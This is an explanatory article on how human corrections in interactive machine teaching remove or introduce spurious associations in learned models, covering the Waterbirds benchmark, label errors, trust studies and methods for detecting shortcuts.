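# Interactive machine teaching: how human corrections remove or introduce spurious associations in learned models

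## What a spurious association is and what a human correction adds

In interactive machine teaching, a person builds a machine-learned model by choosing what to teach it, then repeatedly inspecting and correcting what it has learned. This person, the teacher, may be a domain expert, a software developer, a paid annotator or an ordinary user. A correction is any input from the teacher meant to change what the model has learned, such as a label, a marked region of an image or a stated rule. Corrections matter because models often pick up patterns that hold in their training examples but fail elsewhere. Someone who knows the subject can often see that such a pattern is accidental, but they can also be wrong, in which case their correction adds the mistake to the model.

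Suppose a birdwatcher wants to train a model to sort photographs into water birds and land birds. She collects photographs and gives each one a label, which is the right answer. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match her labels. A feature is anything in a photograph that the model can use, such as a webbed foot or a patch of blue. She wants the model to generalise, meaning to give right answers on photographs outside the training set. But people mostly photograph ducks on ponds and woodpeckers in woods, so the patch of blue predicts the label about as well as the foot does. A model that answers "water bird" whenever a photograph contains a patch of blue will be right about most of these photographs but will misclassify a duck on a lawn.

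In this example, the bird is the core feature, meaning the feature that should determine the label. The link between background and label is a spurious association because it holds in the training data but not under the conditions in which people will use the model. It becomes a shortcut when the model uses it to make predictions. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to instability, since such links tend to change when real-world data shift.

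Whether the background is spurious depends on the task, not on the photographs. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) note in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that if someone wanted to sort the birds by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird's appearance would be the distraction. They also distinguish associations that exist in the world (water birds spend more time on water) from those introduced during data collection, as when only the water-bird photographs carry a photographer's signature.

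The survey by Ye and colleagues takes its title from Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out each answer with a hoof for his owner and trainer, Wilhelm von Osten. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse read numbers off cards correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% when nobody present did. The difference arose because Hans was watching for a slight jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right count. The shortcut came from his teacher, and checks by people who knew the answers kept seeming to confirm his ability.

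### Worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the bird example into a benchmark, Waterbirds. They cut birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto new scenes, either ocean and lake or bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird sits on the matching background. Bird and background together define four groups, whose sizes *ExMap* (2024) lists:

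| Group | Training images | Test images | Does the rule "look at the background" get it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | Yes |
| Land bird on water | 184 | 2,255 | No |
| Water bird on land | 56 | 642 | No |
| Water bird on water | 1,057 | 642 | Yes |

A model that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly, but it would misclassify every image in two of the groups. Worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any single group, shows this failure because it would be zero for this model.

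When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on the Waterbirds dataset using standard methods, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set but only 60.0% in its worst group. The average stayed high because they weighted each group by its share of the training data. Water birds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a model could get every one of them wrong and lose only about 1.2 percentage points. The same network scored 100% on every group in training. It had probably memorised the few exceptions, such as water birds on land, while still relying on the background for everything else. Steinmann and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of very large networks.

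The worst-group score from ordinary training on this benchmark varies between experiments. Sagawa and colleagues got 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports 74.1% from a newer comparison, in which the best method reached 94.0%. A claimed improvement therefore means little without a baseline from the same experiment.

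### Why the data cannot settle the question

Without the exceptions, the birdwatcher has 50 water birds, all on water, and 50 land birds, all on land. A model could classify all 100 photographs correctly by looking at either the bird or the background. Training rewards low error, which doesn't distinguish the two rules, so the one the model learns depends on other things, such as which pattern is easier to fit. Adding a thousand photographs taken the same way, or holding some back for a test, would not help, because the two rules would give the same answer every time. A photograph of a duck in a forest would distinguish them, but only if it were labeled by someone who knows that the bird is what counts.

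A few exceptions to a spurious association help only if the core feature predicts the training labels better than the spurious feature does, which isn't guaranteed. In Waterbirds, a perfect bird rule would score 100% on the training set, while the background rule would score only 95%.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, constructed a case with exceptions of every kind in which the data still leave the question open. Take images of handwritten digits with two features, shape and colour, and a label with two values. Across the whole dataset, the label agrees with both features in 63.75% of images, with shape alone in 11.25%, with colour alone in 21.25% and with neither in 3.75%. Two quite different processes could have produced those figures, each by mixing two equal batches of data:

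- Shape determines the label, with 25% noise. Colour merely follows the label, agreeing with it 80% of the time in the first batch and 90% in the second.
- Colour determines the label, with 15% noise. Shape merely follows the label, agreeing with it 80% of the time in the first batch and 70% in the second.

The two datasets have the same distribution once their batches are pooled. In both, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, and both features agree with it 63.75% of the time (0.75 × 0.85). Yet a model should rely on shape if the first process generated the data, and on colour if the second did.

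Two causal models, or accounts of what produces what, can generate the same training distribution but differ in which feature is stable. Lin and colleagues prove that for any pooled dataset of this type, one can construct a second process that generates the same distribution with a different stable feature, as long as the spurious feature is related to the label at all.

They also trained several methods on both kinds of digits, then tested them on data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. "Learning from failures" concentrates on examples that a cruder model gets wrong. "Environment inference" infers the batches from an ordinary model's behaviour. "Invariant risk minimisation" uses the true batches and looks for a single predictor that is optimal in all of them.

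| Method | Knows the batches? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Every method without batch information fails on one of the two datasets. With batch information, a method can identify the stable feature, because that feature's agreement with the label stays the same across batches while the other feature's agreement varies.

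One objection is that methods with no such information often do well on published benchmarks. Lin and colleagues answer that these methods contain an assumption, for instance that the feature an ordinary model relies on most must be the spurious one. This is true of the shape digits, where environment inference does well, but the reverse is true of the colour digits. The assumption is also outside information, supplied by the method's designer, who may never have seen the data. Such assumptions may be correct, but the theorem means that the training data cannot be used to confirm them.

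### What comes in with the teacher

So the deciding information has to come from outside the data, and a teacher is one source of it. The amount needed can be small. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), one annotator marked the bird and background patches in 287 Waterbirds images. This took a little over four hours and was enough to train a detector that separates bird from background across the training set.

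People can also provide corrections through group labels. Sagawa and colleagues labelled every training image with its group and used Group DRO, a training method that minimises error on the worst-performing group instead of average error. With early stopping, their model reached 86.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 60.0% for the best of their ordinarily trained models.

The teacher's information need not be exact, either. In a second task, recognising blond hair in celebrity portraits, gender was the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender tags and instead supplied tags for lipstick and four distracting attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct tags and 37.8% with ordinary training.

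A teacher's mistakes reach the model the same way her valid corrections do. Suppose the birdwatcher with the 100 matching photographs wrongly tells the model to rely on the background. The model will still score 100% on those photographs and on any others of the same kind, so they can't expose her mistake. Data that could expose it would have shown which feature matters without her help. Random slips are easier to detect than a consistent error like hers, because a stray wrong label stands out against many right ones.

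The original Waterbirds labels consistently count three species of land bird as water birds, a known error. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, a 2025 paper on Group DRO and its successors, describes an experiment that made the benchmark harder by training on waterfowl and testing on seabirds within the smallest group. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.7% instead of falling, which the label error explained. With the labels corrected, Group DRO scored 94.1% on the original task. That 3.5-point gain is more than twice the spread among the five methods with group labels in the same comparison, which ranged from 89.2% to 90.8%.

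*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still contains the fault in its species list, which marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as "water". None of them is among the seabirds and waterfowl that Sagawa and colleagues list in their written definition. Terns are, and all three names contain the letters "tern", so a careless text search probably caused the error. If so, the people who built the standard test for shortcuts used a shortcut to label these birds, relying on letters in their names.

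Annotators can also mislabel images because they lack knowledge of the subject. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), experts re-examined the wildlife pictures in ImageNet, a large and widely used image collection, and found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong. The original annotators' inexperience was probably the largest cause. In the class "kit fox", which is a single species, 92% of the images show young foxes of other species, because "kit" is also the word for any young fox. A model trained on those labels would learn to recognise fox cubs, and its mistakes would be counted as correct in a test with labels from the same source.

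### Labels, and who controls the teaching

The birdwatcher's project is supervised learning because every training example has a label. In semi-supervised learning, only some examples have labels, and the model also learns from the rest. In unsupervised learning, there are no labels, and the model looks for structure such as clusters, which may group the photographs by scenery. Adding unlabelled photographs would not fix her 50-and-50 dataset. Unlabelled photographs of ducks in forests would show that the same bird can appear against different backgrounds, but not whether the label follows the bird or the background.

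Somebody has to supply that information, and approaches differ in who decides what to supply. In *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023) classify these approaches by who controls the process. They warn that the field's terms are confusing and sometimes contradictory.

In active learning, the system chooses which examples a person labels. If the pool contains a duck in a forest, labeling that one image could be enough to tell the birdwatcher's two rules apart. But many such systems choose the images on which the model is least certain, and a model that already relies on the background may be quite certain of the wrong answer for that duck, so the system would never select it. If every photograph in the pool has a matching background, no label will distinguish the two rules.

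Interactive machine learning involves a closer exchange, in which people do more than answer requests for labels. *Interactive Training* (2025) gives correcting predictions and adjusting inputs as examples. In machine teaching, control passes to the human expert. Simard and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Teaching*, set out to look at model building from the teacher's perspective. A teacher who suspects the background can go and find ducks in forests, or state outright that the background is irrelevant, without waiting for the model to ask. (Some theorists use "machine teaching" for a separate mathematical problem, finding the best training set for a known algorithm and a known target model, with no person in the loop.)

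*Interactive machine teaching*, by Ramos, Meek and colleagues, describes an iterative version of this process that is open to people with no training in machine learning. It relies more on their judgement than active learning does. In active learning, the system chooses the questions, and an annotator who misunderstands the task answers them wrongly. In interactive machine teaching, the teacher also chooses the questions, so a teacher with the same misunderstanding may never think to look for the duck in the forest.

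## How a teaching session runs and how people teach

In a teaching session, the teacher decides what the model should recognise, finds and labels examples, tells the model which features to use, looks at its mistakes and makes changes. Simard and colleagues wrote this cycle out as an algorithm in *Machine Teaching*. Ramos and colleagues later built an "integrated teaching environment" on the same principles and used it to observe how people with no machine-learning training teach. With an older tool, Microsoft's *Platform for Interactive Concept Learning (PICL)* (2015), for example, teachers can build classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories, without having to start a training run or tune an algorithm.

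### The teaching loop

A teaching session starts with planning. Simard and colleagues define a concept as a mapping from any example to a label, so a complete plan would specify the label of every possible example, which few teachers can do in advance. In their illustration, a teacher building a classifier for gardening web pages counts botanical gardens as gardening, then changes her mind. If she has labelled every page "gardening" or "not gardening", she has to go back through her labels. Giving botanical gardens their own category would let her change only how that category relates to the main one. She can also mark a page "undecided" and return to it. Similarly, the birdwatcher could label herons separately and decide later whether a bird that wades but rarely swims is a water bird.

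To find examples, the teacher starts a PICL session by picking at least one feature and running a text search for a few positive and negative items. She can then keep searching or let the system propose items. Simard and colleagues favour searching, because a random draw rarely turns up unusual cases. Someone teaching a model to recognise recipes might search for "source of proteins" and discover that insect recipes exist. The birdwatcher could likewise search for ducks on grass, provided that her pool contains some. Simard and colleagues advise collecting unlabelled data indiscriminately, because a selective collection may lack the cases that matter and storage costs almost nothing compared with a teacher's time.

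Once PICL has a first model, it fills in that model's most likely label on each new item, and the teacher corrects the wrong ones. Microsoft's reasons are that this saves time and that correcting the model shows the teacher where it is weak. But a wrong label that the teacher overlooks goes into the training data as though she had chosen it.

She also supplies features, which she selects from an existing set or creates herself, such as a list of words to look for. A teacher might choose "recipe" over "the" as a sign of a recipe page, even if "the" happened to give better results on the training set. Simard and colleagues call such features "immune to over-training" because the teacher chooses them without consulting that set. This is a good reason to expect human teaching to prevent some shortcuts, but only those that arise from accidents in the sample. A teacher who believes that water matters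 will still choose "pond" as readily as "webbed foot".

PICL retrains whenever she changes a label or a feature, and a status bar lists the actions that the current model does not yet reflect. PICL also holds back part of her labelled data as a test set and displays the model's score on it. This score has the same weakness described earlier for held-back photographs, because the test items come from the same searches and person as the training items.

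While the model fits all her labels, the teacher searches the pool for an item that it gets wrong and adds that item, correctly labelled, to the training set. When the model can no longer fit them all, she looks for the cause. If a label is wrong, she corrects it. Otherwise she adds or edits a feature, trains a small model to serve as a feature, or changes the relations between categories. Then she goes back to searching. The published algorithm runs "forever" unless the model meets a quality criterion. Simard and colleagues say that such a criterion is hard to choose, and their fallback is to pause when the teacher runs out of time or money.

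### Wrong labels and missing features

Suppose the birdwatcher's model receives only two features, the bird's size and the background colour. Two of her photographs show a medium-sized bird on grass, and she has labelled the first "water bird" and the second "land bird". The model receives the same input for both, so it makes the same prediction, which must contradict at least one label. The first bird may be a duck and the second a pheasant. Then both labels are right, and the model lacks a feature that distinguishes the birds, such as foot shape. Or both may be pheasants, and she clicked the wrong button for the first.

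Software cannot determine whether a training error comes from a wrong label or a missing feature. Meek (2016) shows this in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* with a training set of two objects, one labelled 1 and the other 0. The correct label may be 1 for every object, which would make the second label a mistake, or the model may lack a feature that separates the two objects. The data are the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the subject can decide. Relabelling the second object and adding a feature that separates the two would each remove the training error, whatever its cause, so the wrong repair can look as successful as the right one.

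Meek proves that every prediction error involves at least one of four faults:

| Type of error | What went wrong | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | An example has the wrong label | Correct the label |
| Representation | No model available with the current features fits the labels | Add a feature or use a more flexible kind of model |
| Learner | A model that fits exists, but training did not select it | Use an algorithm that always finds a fit when there is one |
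| Boundary | The training set lacks an example that would have settled the case | Add the example and retrain |

A representation error can occur even when the teacher has forgotten nothing about the subject. Simard and colleagues describe a label that applies when exactly one of two features, A and B, is present. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence, cannot express this rule from A and B alone. Adding a third feature for "A and B together" fixes this, because the score A + B − 2(A and B) equals 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise.

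Software can recognise a boundary error by adding the correctly labelled example, retraining and checking whether the model now gets it right. It can rule out learner errors by using a consistent algorithm, Meek's term for one that fits the training set whenever a fit is possible. Logistic regression is consistent only without the usual penalty on large weights. The teacher must then tell mislabelling errors from representation errors. To help her, Meek suggests displaying the smallest set of labelled examples that still contains an error. The birdwatcher would see her two birds on grass instead of several hundred photographs.

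This diagnosis suits models with a modest number of readable features. A large image network, like the one Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, can fit every training label and still rely on a shortcut. Wrong labels and reliance on the wrong feature may therefore produce no training errors, which leaves the teacher with no signal to start a repair. A shortcut also produces no prediction error of any type until the model is given an example on which the shortcut fails. If the birdwatcher finds a misclassified duck on a lawn, adds it and sees the model get it right, the test for a boundary error comes out positive, but the model may have either learned to look at the bird or just memorized that duck.

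### How non-experts build and judge models

People who build models without a teaching tool rarely follow a cycle like this. For *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, Yang, Suh and colleagues interviewed 14 people who were building models for their own purposes and had no degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or artificial intelligence. They also interviewed 10 consultants some of these people had hired, and collected 98 survey replies from other non-experts. The interviewees included a botanist, several managers and an artist who made wearable robots.

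Most of the non-experts started with a dataset they already had rather than a problem. They thought of the algorithm as something that takes inputs and returns predictions and a score. They tried the available algorithms until one was accurate enough, and if none was, they changed the goal. Many treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of performance, and Yang and colleagues report that problematic and even invalid models went into use as a result. None of the non-experts interviewed expressed any doubt that their own models were valid.

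Most of them knew their subject well. They suggested features, interpreted the data and objected when a consultant wanted to handle it in a way that made no sense. So they could probably have recognised a spurious association, but the number they were watching would not reveal one. The researchers recruited through professional contacts, mailing lists and online forums, and the sample leans towards software engineers and hobbyists, so we can't tell from it how common the habit is among, for example, doctors or lawyers.

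A tool can build better habits into the process. Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos, in *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, first watched six experts from the group that had developed machine teaching. Each had 35 minutes to build a classifier for articles about films and television, using a pool of 90,000 news articles and blog posts and a tool called MATE. On average the experts gave 69 labels and wrote 76 keywords, grouped into seven features. One expert, who looked up a list of 248 recent film titles, accounts for much of the keyword figure. (That list would also have gone out of date as new films appeared.)

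All six began with a "cold start" phase and then moved repeatedly between three others, which the researchers named boundary, challenge and testing. To get the next article, they could search by keyword or draw one at random. They could also ask MATE for an article that contained a given feature, that the model classified with low confidence, or that it predicted as positive. Another option was to ask for likely mistakes, which MATE found by comparing the model with a second one that used all the words in an article.

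In a second study, Wall and colleagues turned the experts' habits into notifications and showed these to some of the novices. Both groups of novices built models comparable to the experts', but those with guidance found the work less effortful and less mentally demanding. The guidance seems to have made teaching easier without making the models much better, at least on a topic as familiar as films.

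A teacher using this process has no fixed test set, and she can judge the model by counting how many of its positive predictions are correct. This check misses the false negatives that a shortcut causes. If the birdwatcher reviews only the photographs that her model calls water birds, she may notice a robin beside a pond, but she will never see the duck on the lawn, because the model has classified it as a land bird.

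In *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models*, Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues studied how people explain a concept when nothing restricts them. They asked 12 people to teach an imaginary learner called Pixie, voiced by a researcher, to recognise a person playing tennis, a person riding a bicycle or a bird's nest in use. The participants first explained the concept without pictures, then labelled printed images, then corrected labels that Pixie had supposedly given to images.

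Participants tended to state a general rule first and add exceptions after seeing images that contradicted it. One description of tennis included a racket and a ball, but also shorts, a sweatband and a green rectangular court. The participant qualified these features with words such as "often" and "mostly". A system that accepts only yes-or-no features would lose those qualifiers, and the green court would then be a spurious association introduced by the teacher. Eight of the 12 said they had adjusted their explanations to what they thought Pixie could understand, much as a real teacher must guess which features a network uses. Several wanted to know what Pixie could see in an image.

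### Order effects and trust

A teacher who reviews a model's errors also forms an opinion of the model, which may affect how carefully she checks it. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021), Nourani and colleagues found an order effect, meaning that the sequence in which people saw the system's successes and failures changed their judgement of it. People who saw it succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes in their own decisions, while those who saw it fail early underestimated it. In teaching, the first group would correspond to teachers who approve things they should correct.

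Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, doubted that this carried over to explanatory interactive learning (XIL), because Nourani's participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system. In XIL, the teacher corrects both the model's answers and its explanations of which features drove them. The researchers ran two experiments designed to resemble XIL, with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box around the region that had supposedly led a classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The classifier did not exist, and the researchers had positioned every box themselves.

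In the first experiment, 359 people each reviewed 40 images. The box was in the right place on 60% of them in every condition, but the errors came at different times:

| Condition | Boxes right, first half | Boxes right, second half | Accuracy of participants' boxes | Overlap with misplaced boxes on hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 40% | 80% | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Constant | 60% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
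| Worsening | 80% | 40% | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Accuracy is the share of the true face region that a participant's box covered. The last column measures the extent to which people left misplaced boxes where they were. Someone who corrected every error perfectly would still score about 0.13 on this measure, because half of the misplaced boxes already covered a quarter of the face. People who met many errors early deferred slightly less to the model, but only when the face was hard to find. Their ratings of the model did not differ from those of the other groups.

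The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions. In the first session, the boxes were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the model supposedly updated. The second session was the same for everyone, with 60% of the boxes right. Accuracy in the second session was 0.78 in all three groups, and agreement with the model ranged from 0.61 to 0.63. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they believe a model has changed.

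Both sets of findings may be right. Nourani's participants could lean on the system while making their own decisions, whereas Pesenti's had to check every box against a face that was usually visible. The one clear order effect in the newer study appeared on the hard images, so order may matter more when the teacher is unsure, though the researchers did not test anything harder than a blurred face. Randomising the order within a session is an easy precaution, but it would not address another concern the researchers mention, that people may trust a machine too much if it chooses the items and picks easy ones. Image difficulty had a far larger effect than order. In the first experiment, accuracy was 0.88 on easy images and 0.62 on hard ones.

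Correcting a system might also change trust, regardless of the order of the errors. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) investigated this in three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. The experiments followed up their 2020 study, in which people who corrected a face detector trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who did not, whether or not the detector improved.

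In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed 90 images in three rounds. The detector was again fictitious and was right 80% of the time throughout. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. Neither trust nor estimated accuracy differed significantly between the groups, although accuracy came close (p = 0.050), so the detailed results are weaker than the abstract's claim that correcting lowered both. The groups did differ significantly in perceived change, with those who corrected boxes taking a more negative view of how the system had developed. Telling people that the system was learning from their feedback made no difference. Two of the four conditions reused data from the 2020 study, so the experiment is only partly a new test.

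The other two experiments used text, with 144 crowdworkers in one and 94 students in the other. A classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and showed the five words that contributed most to each decision. One group gave no feedback for the system to use, a second corrected the classification and rated the words, and a third also edited the list of words. Trust and perceived accuracy did not differ between the groups in either experiment.

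Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting a box means fixing an obvious error. Choosing the five words that best identify a history passage is partly a matter of opinion, so editing the list may feel more like adjusting the system to match one's own view. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary subjectivity directly. The text task also differed in material and length, and it offered explanations. Any of these differences could account for the result.

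A teacher's feeling that a model has improved since her last correction is poor evidence that it has. The system in these experiments was 80% accurate in every round, but participants in every condition of the image experiment thought it had become less accurate between the first round and the third. In both text experiments, participants thought it had become more accurate. The students also rated the displayed words as more relevant by the end, although the classifier's reasoning had not changed and still contained three faults that the researchers had introduced by making "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" count as signs of history.

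The face-detector results seem to conflict with the consultants' report to Yang and colleagues that clients trusted a model more if they took part in building it. But those clients were following the progress of their own project, while Honeycutt's participants were paid to correct mistakes made by a stranger's model.

### What simulated systems leave out

In all five of these experiments, the system deliberately did not use the participants' corrections. If a system improves after feedback, researchers can't tell whether people trust it more because they gave feedback or because its output got better. When every group sees the same output, a difference between groups can only come from the act of correcting or from what people believe about correcting.

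However, such experiments cannot show whether the corrections would have helped or harmed a model, or how a teacher adjusts when a correction works, has no visible effect or breaks something that used to work. Honeycutt and colleagues also point out that their participants had to give feedback, whereas most real users can choose whether to. The sessions were also short, averaging between 11 and 24 minutes.

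The face tasks also don't test the judgement needed to remove a shortcut. Almost anyone can see whether a box surrounds a face, but deciding whether a model should use the water behind a bird, or a mark at the edge of an X-ray, takes knowledge of the subject and of how the data was collected. Accurate box-dragging is evidence that people can carry out a correction once they know what is wrong, but much weaker evidence that they can find the problem themselves.

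Many other experiments replace the person with a simulated teacher, a program that gives feedback from stored correct answers. In these experiments the model really learns, but the teaching is artificial. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) shows how much of human teaching this can leave out. In the study, 34 people watched six videos of two robots at different stages of learning and described how they would help, giving 204 free-form answers. Some would have rewarded good behaviour, while others would have demonstrated the task, suggested a specific change, given the robot a map of the room or deliberately left it alone. They also reacted to different things, including clumsy movement by a robot that was reaching its goal and progress by one that was still failing.

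A program that compares each answer with a stored one and reports the difference does none of this. Hilpert and colleagues propose using their data to build more realistic simulated teachers, though their participants only described what they would do and never taught a robot. Participants in the study by Wall and colleagues taught a model that retrained on their input. But Wall and colleagues compared whole sessions, so their results do not show the effect of any single correction.

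## Finding the associations a model relies on

A teacher can look for the shortcuts a model relies on by reading explanations of single predictions, using software to group thousands of explanations, or changing a suspected feature to see whether the prediction changes. All three methods work best on shortcuts that someone already suspects.

### From one heatmap to thousands

For image models, the usual explanation is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its contribution to the prediction. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the model's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score and divides it among the network's units, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. If the birdwatcher's heatmaps highlight the pond but not the duck, her model is probably using the pond as a shortcut.

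An investigator may have to read many heatmaps to find an association the model relies on, and what she notices depends on what she already knows. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) call this investigator bias in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They also find it in global explanations, which describe a model's general behaviour, because many measure only features that the investigator chose in advance.

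Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Anders and colleagues scaled up for large datasets, reduces the number of heatmaps a person has to inspect. It computes a heatmap for every image in a class, links each heatmap to the ones most like it, and uses those links to sort the heatmaps into clusters. If a photographer's signature drives the prediction in 30 of the birdwatcher's photographs, those 30 heatmaps should form a cluster, because they all highlight the same corner. A separability score then measures how far apart the clusters are relative to the spread within them, and a person inspects the classes with high scores.

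On ImageNet, this method found a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes, and mannequin heads in the class "stole", a kind of shawl. Its main advantage over reading single heatmaps is that nobody had to guess these in advance. But the most distinct cluster may not be a shortcut. For "swimming trunks", the top two clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks, and the third contained bare male torsos.

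SpRAy can also miss spurious associations, so a low separability score doesn't show that a class is free of them. Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of the images of one handwritten digit, trained a model, and repeated this for all ten digits. The model trained with coloured eights often classified other coloured digits as eights, but its separability score was close to zero.

In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) apply a similar idea to sound. They extract the segments that explain a classifier's decisions, have audio-language models caption them, and use another language model to identify recurring concepts. They found that one classifier used laughter to predict applause.

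A person still has to decide that laughter is the wrong reason. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses a chest X-ray model that relied on laterality markers, the letters that label the left and right sides of the body. The model's explanations were faithful, but they showed the markers the same way as cloudy patches in the lung. Telling the two apart took prior knowledge of the disease or of how the images were made.

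### Changing the suspected feature

A more direct test is to add the feature and count the predictions that change. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a spurious score for this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The score is the share of inputs that switch to a given class when the feature is added, counting only inputs that lacked the feature and that the model had not already assigned to that class. If the birdwatcher pastes ponds behind 100 birds that her model classifies as land birds and 90 of the predictions change to "water bird", the score is 0.9.

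Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the whole search for text classifiers. Their main test uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads unlabelled pairs and proposes surface cues, each written as a line of code that is true or false of any pair. One example is "the second sentence contains a negation word".
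2. A statistical test keeps the cues that are associated with a label, provided that the association also appears in held-out data.
3. A screening step looks at pairs where the cue is present but the label disagrees with it. If the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often there, the cue stays in.
4. A language model rewrites pairs to remove the cue without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls reliably, the classifier was using the cue.

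The first step produced 625 candidates, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten best after the statistical test. The final step confirmed nine of these for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two widely used language models. Removing cues based on shared words lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points. Researchers already knew that MNLI models rely on shared words and negation, so recovering these cues is a useful check of the method. It is weaker evidence that the method finds unknown shortcuts, since the language model proposing the cues may have read about them in its training data.

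The final step matters because models do not use every association in their data. Three cues for contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa. The cue with the strongest statistical association was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It failed the test on both models, but its measured effect was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 for negation words, which passed. It appears in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

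On film reviews, the method produced candidate words such as "stupid" and "excellent", and none of those tested passed. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success, because such words express the sentiment the task measures. On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, all ten cues passed. Most concerned religion, race or sexual orientation, which are plausible shortcuts. But removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, 67 points on BERT, and insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic.

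The final step can show that a classifier uses a cue, but whether the cue is spurious depends on the first step, which prompts for patterns that are "not logically necessary" for the task. Removing an insult from a comment, for example, may actually make the comment less toxic. If it does, approving the edit as label-preserving would be a false accept, because the edit changed the core feature. In an audit of 100 approved edits, 94 had kept their label.

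The cues were still useful for repair. Ravuru and Srivastava used nine of them to define groups and retrained BERT's last layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the published 70.1% for hand-labelled groups. The method can find only shortcuts that a line of code can express, so it misses those based on topic or writing style.

### Planted signals

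People have used explanations to find some famous shortcuts, such as a network recognising wolves by the snow behind them. But several studies have found that practitioners struggle to find shortcuts this way. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that the successes involved shortcuts people already had in mind, and tested this by planting shortcuts.

They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of dogs (to identify the breed). Into one class of the training images they put a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A model counted as "spurious" if its spurious score for the signal exceeded 0.85, and as "normal" if its score stayed below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high. These are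 the ranges across four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays:

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Spurious model on images with the signal, against an ideal map marking only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models, both on images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models, both on images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

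Higher values are better in the first row and worse in the other two. The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when the image contained one, but they missed the blur even when the image was blurred. They also marked the tag when the model was ignoring it. Heatmaps from normal models scored 0.46 to 0.61 when compared with the ideal map for a spurious model.

The middle row represents a developer who doesn't know about the signal and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert her. The scores don't support this conclusion as clearly as the paper suggests, because three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. The spurious model's heatmaps looked different, but a developer with only one model has nothing to compare them with.

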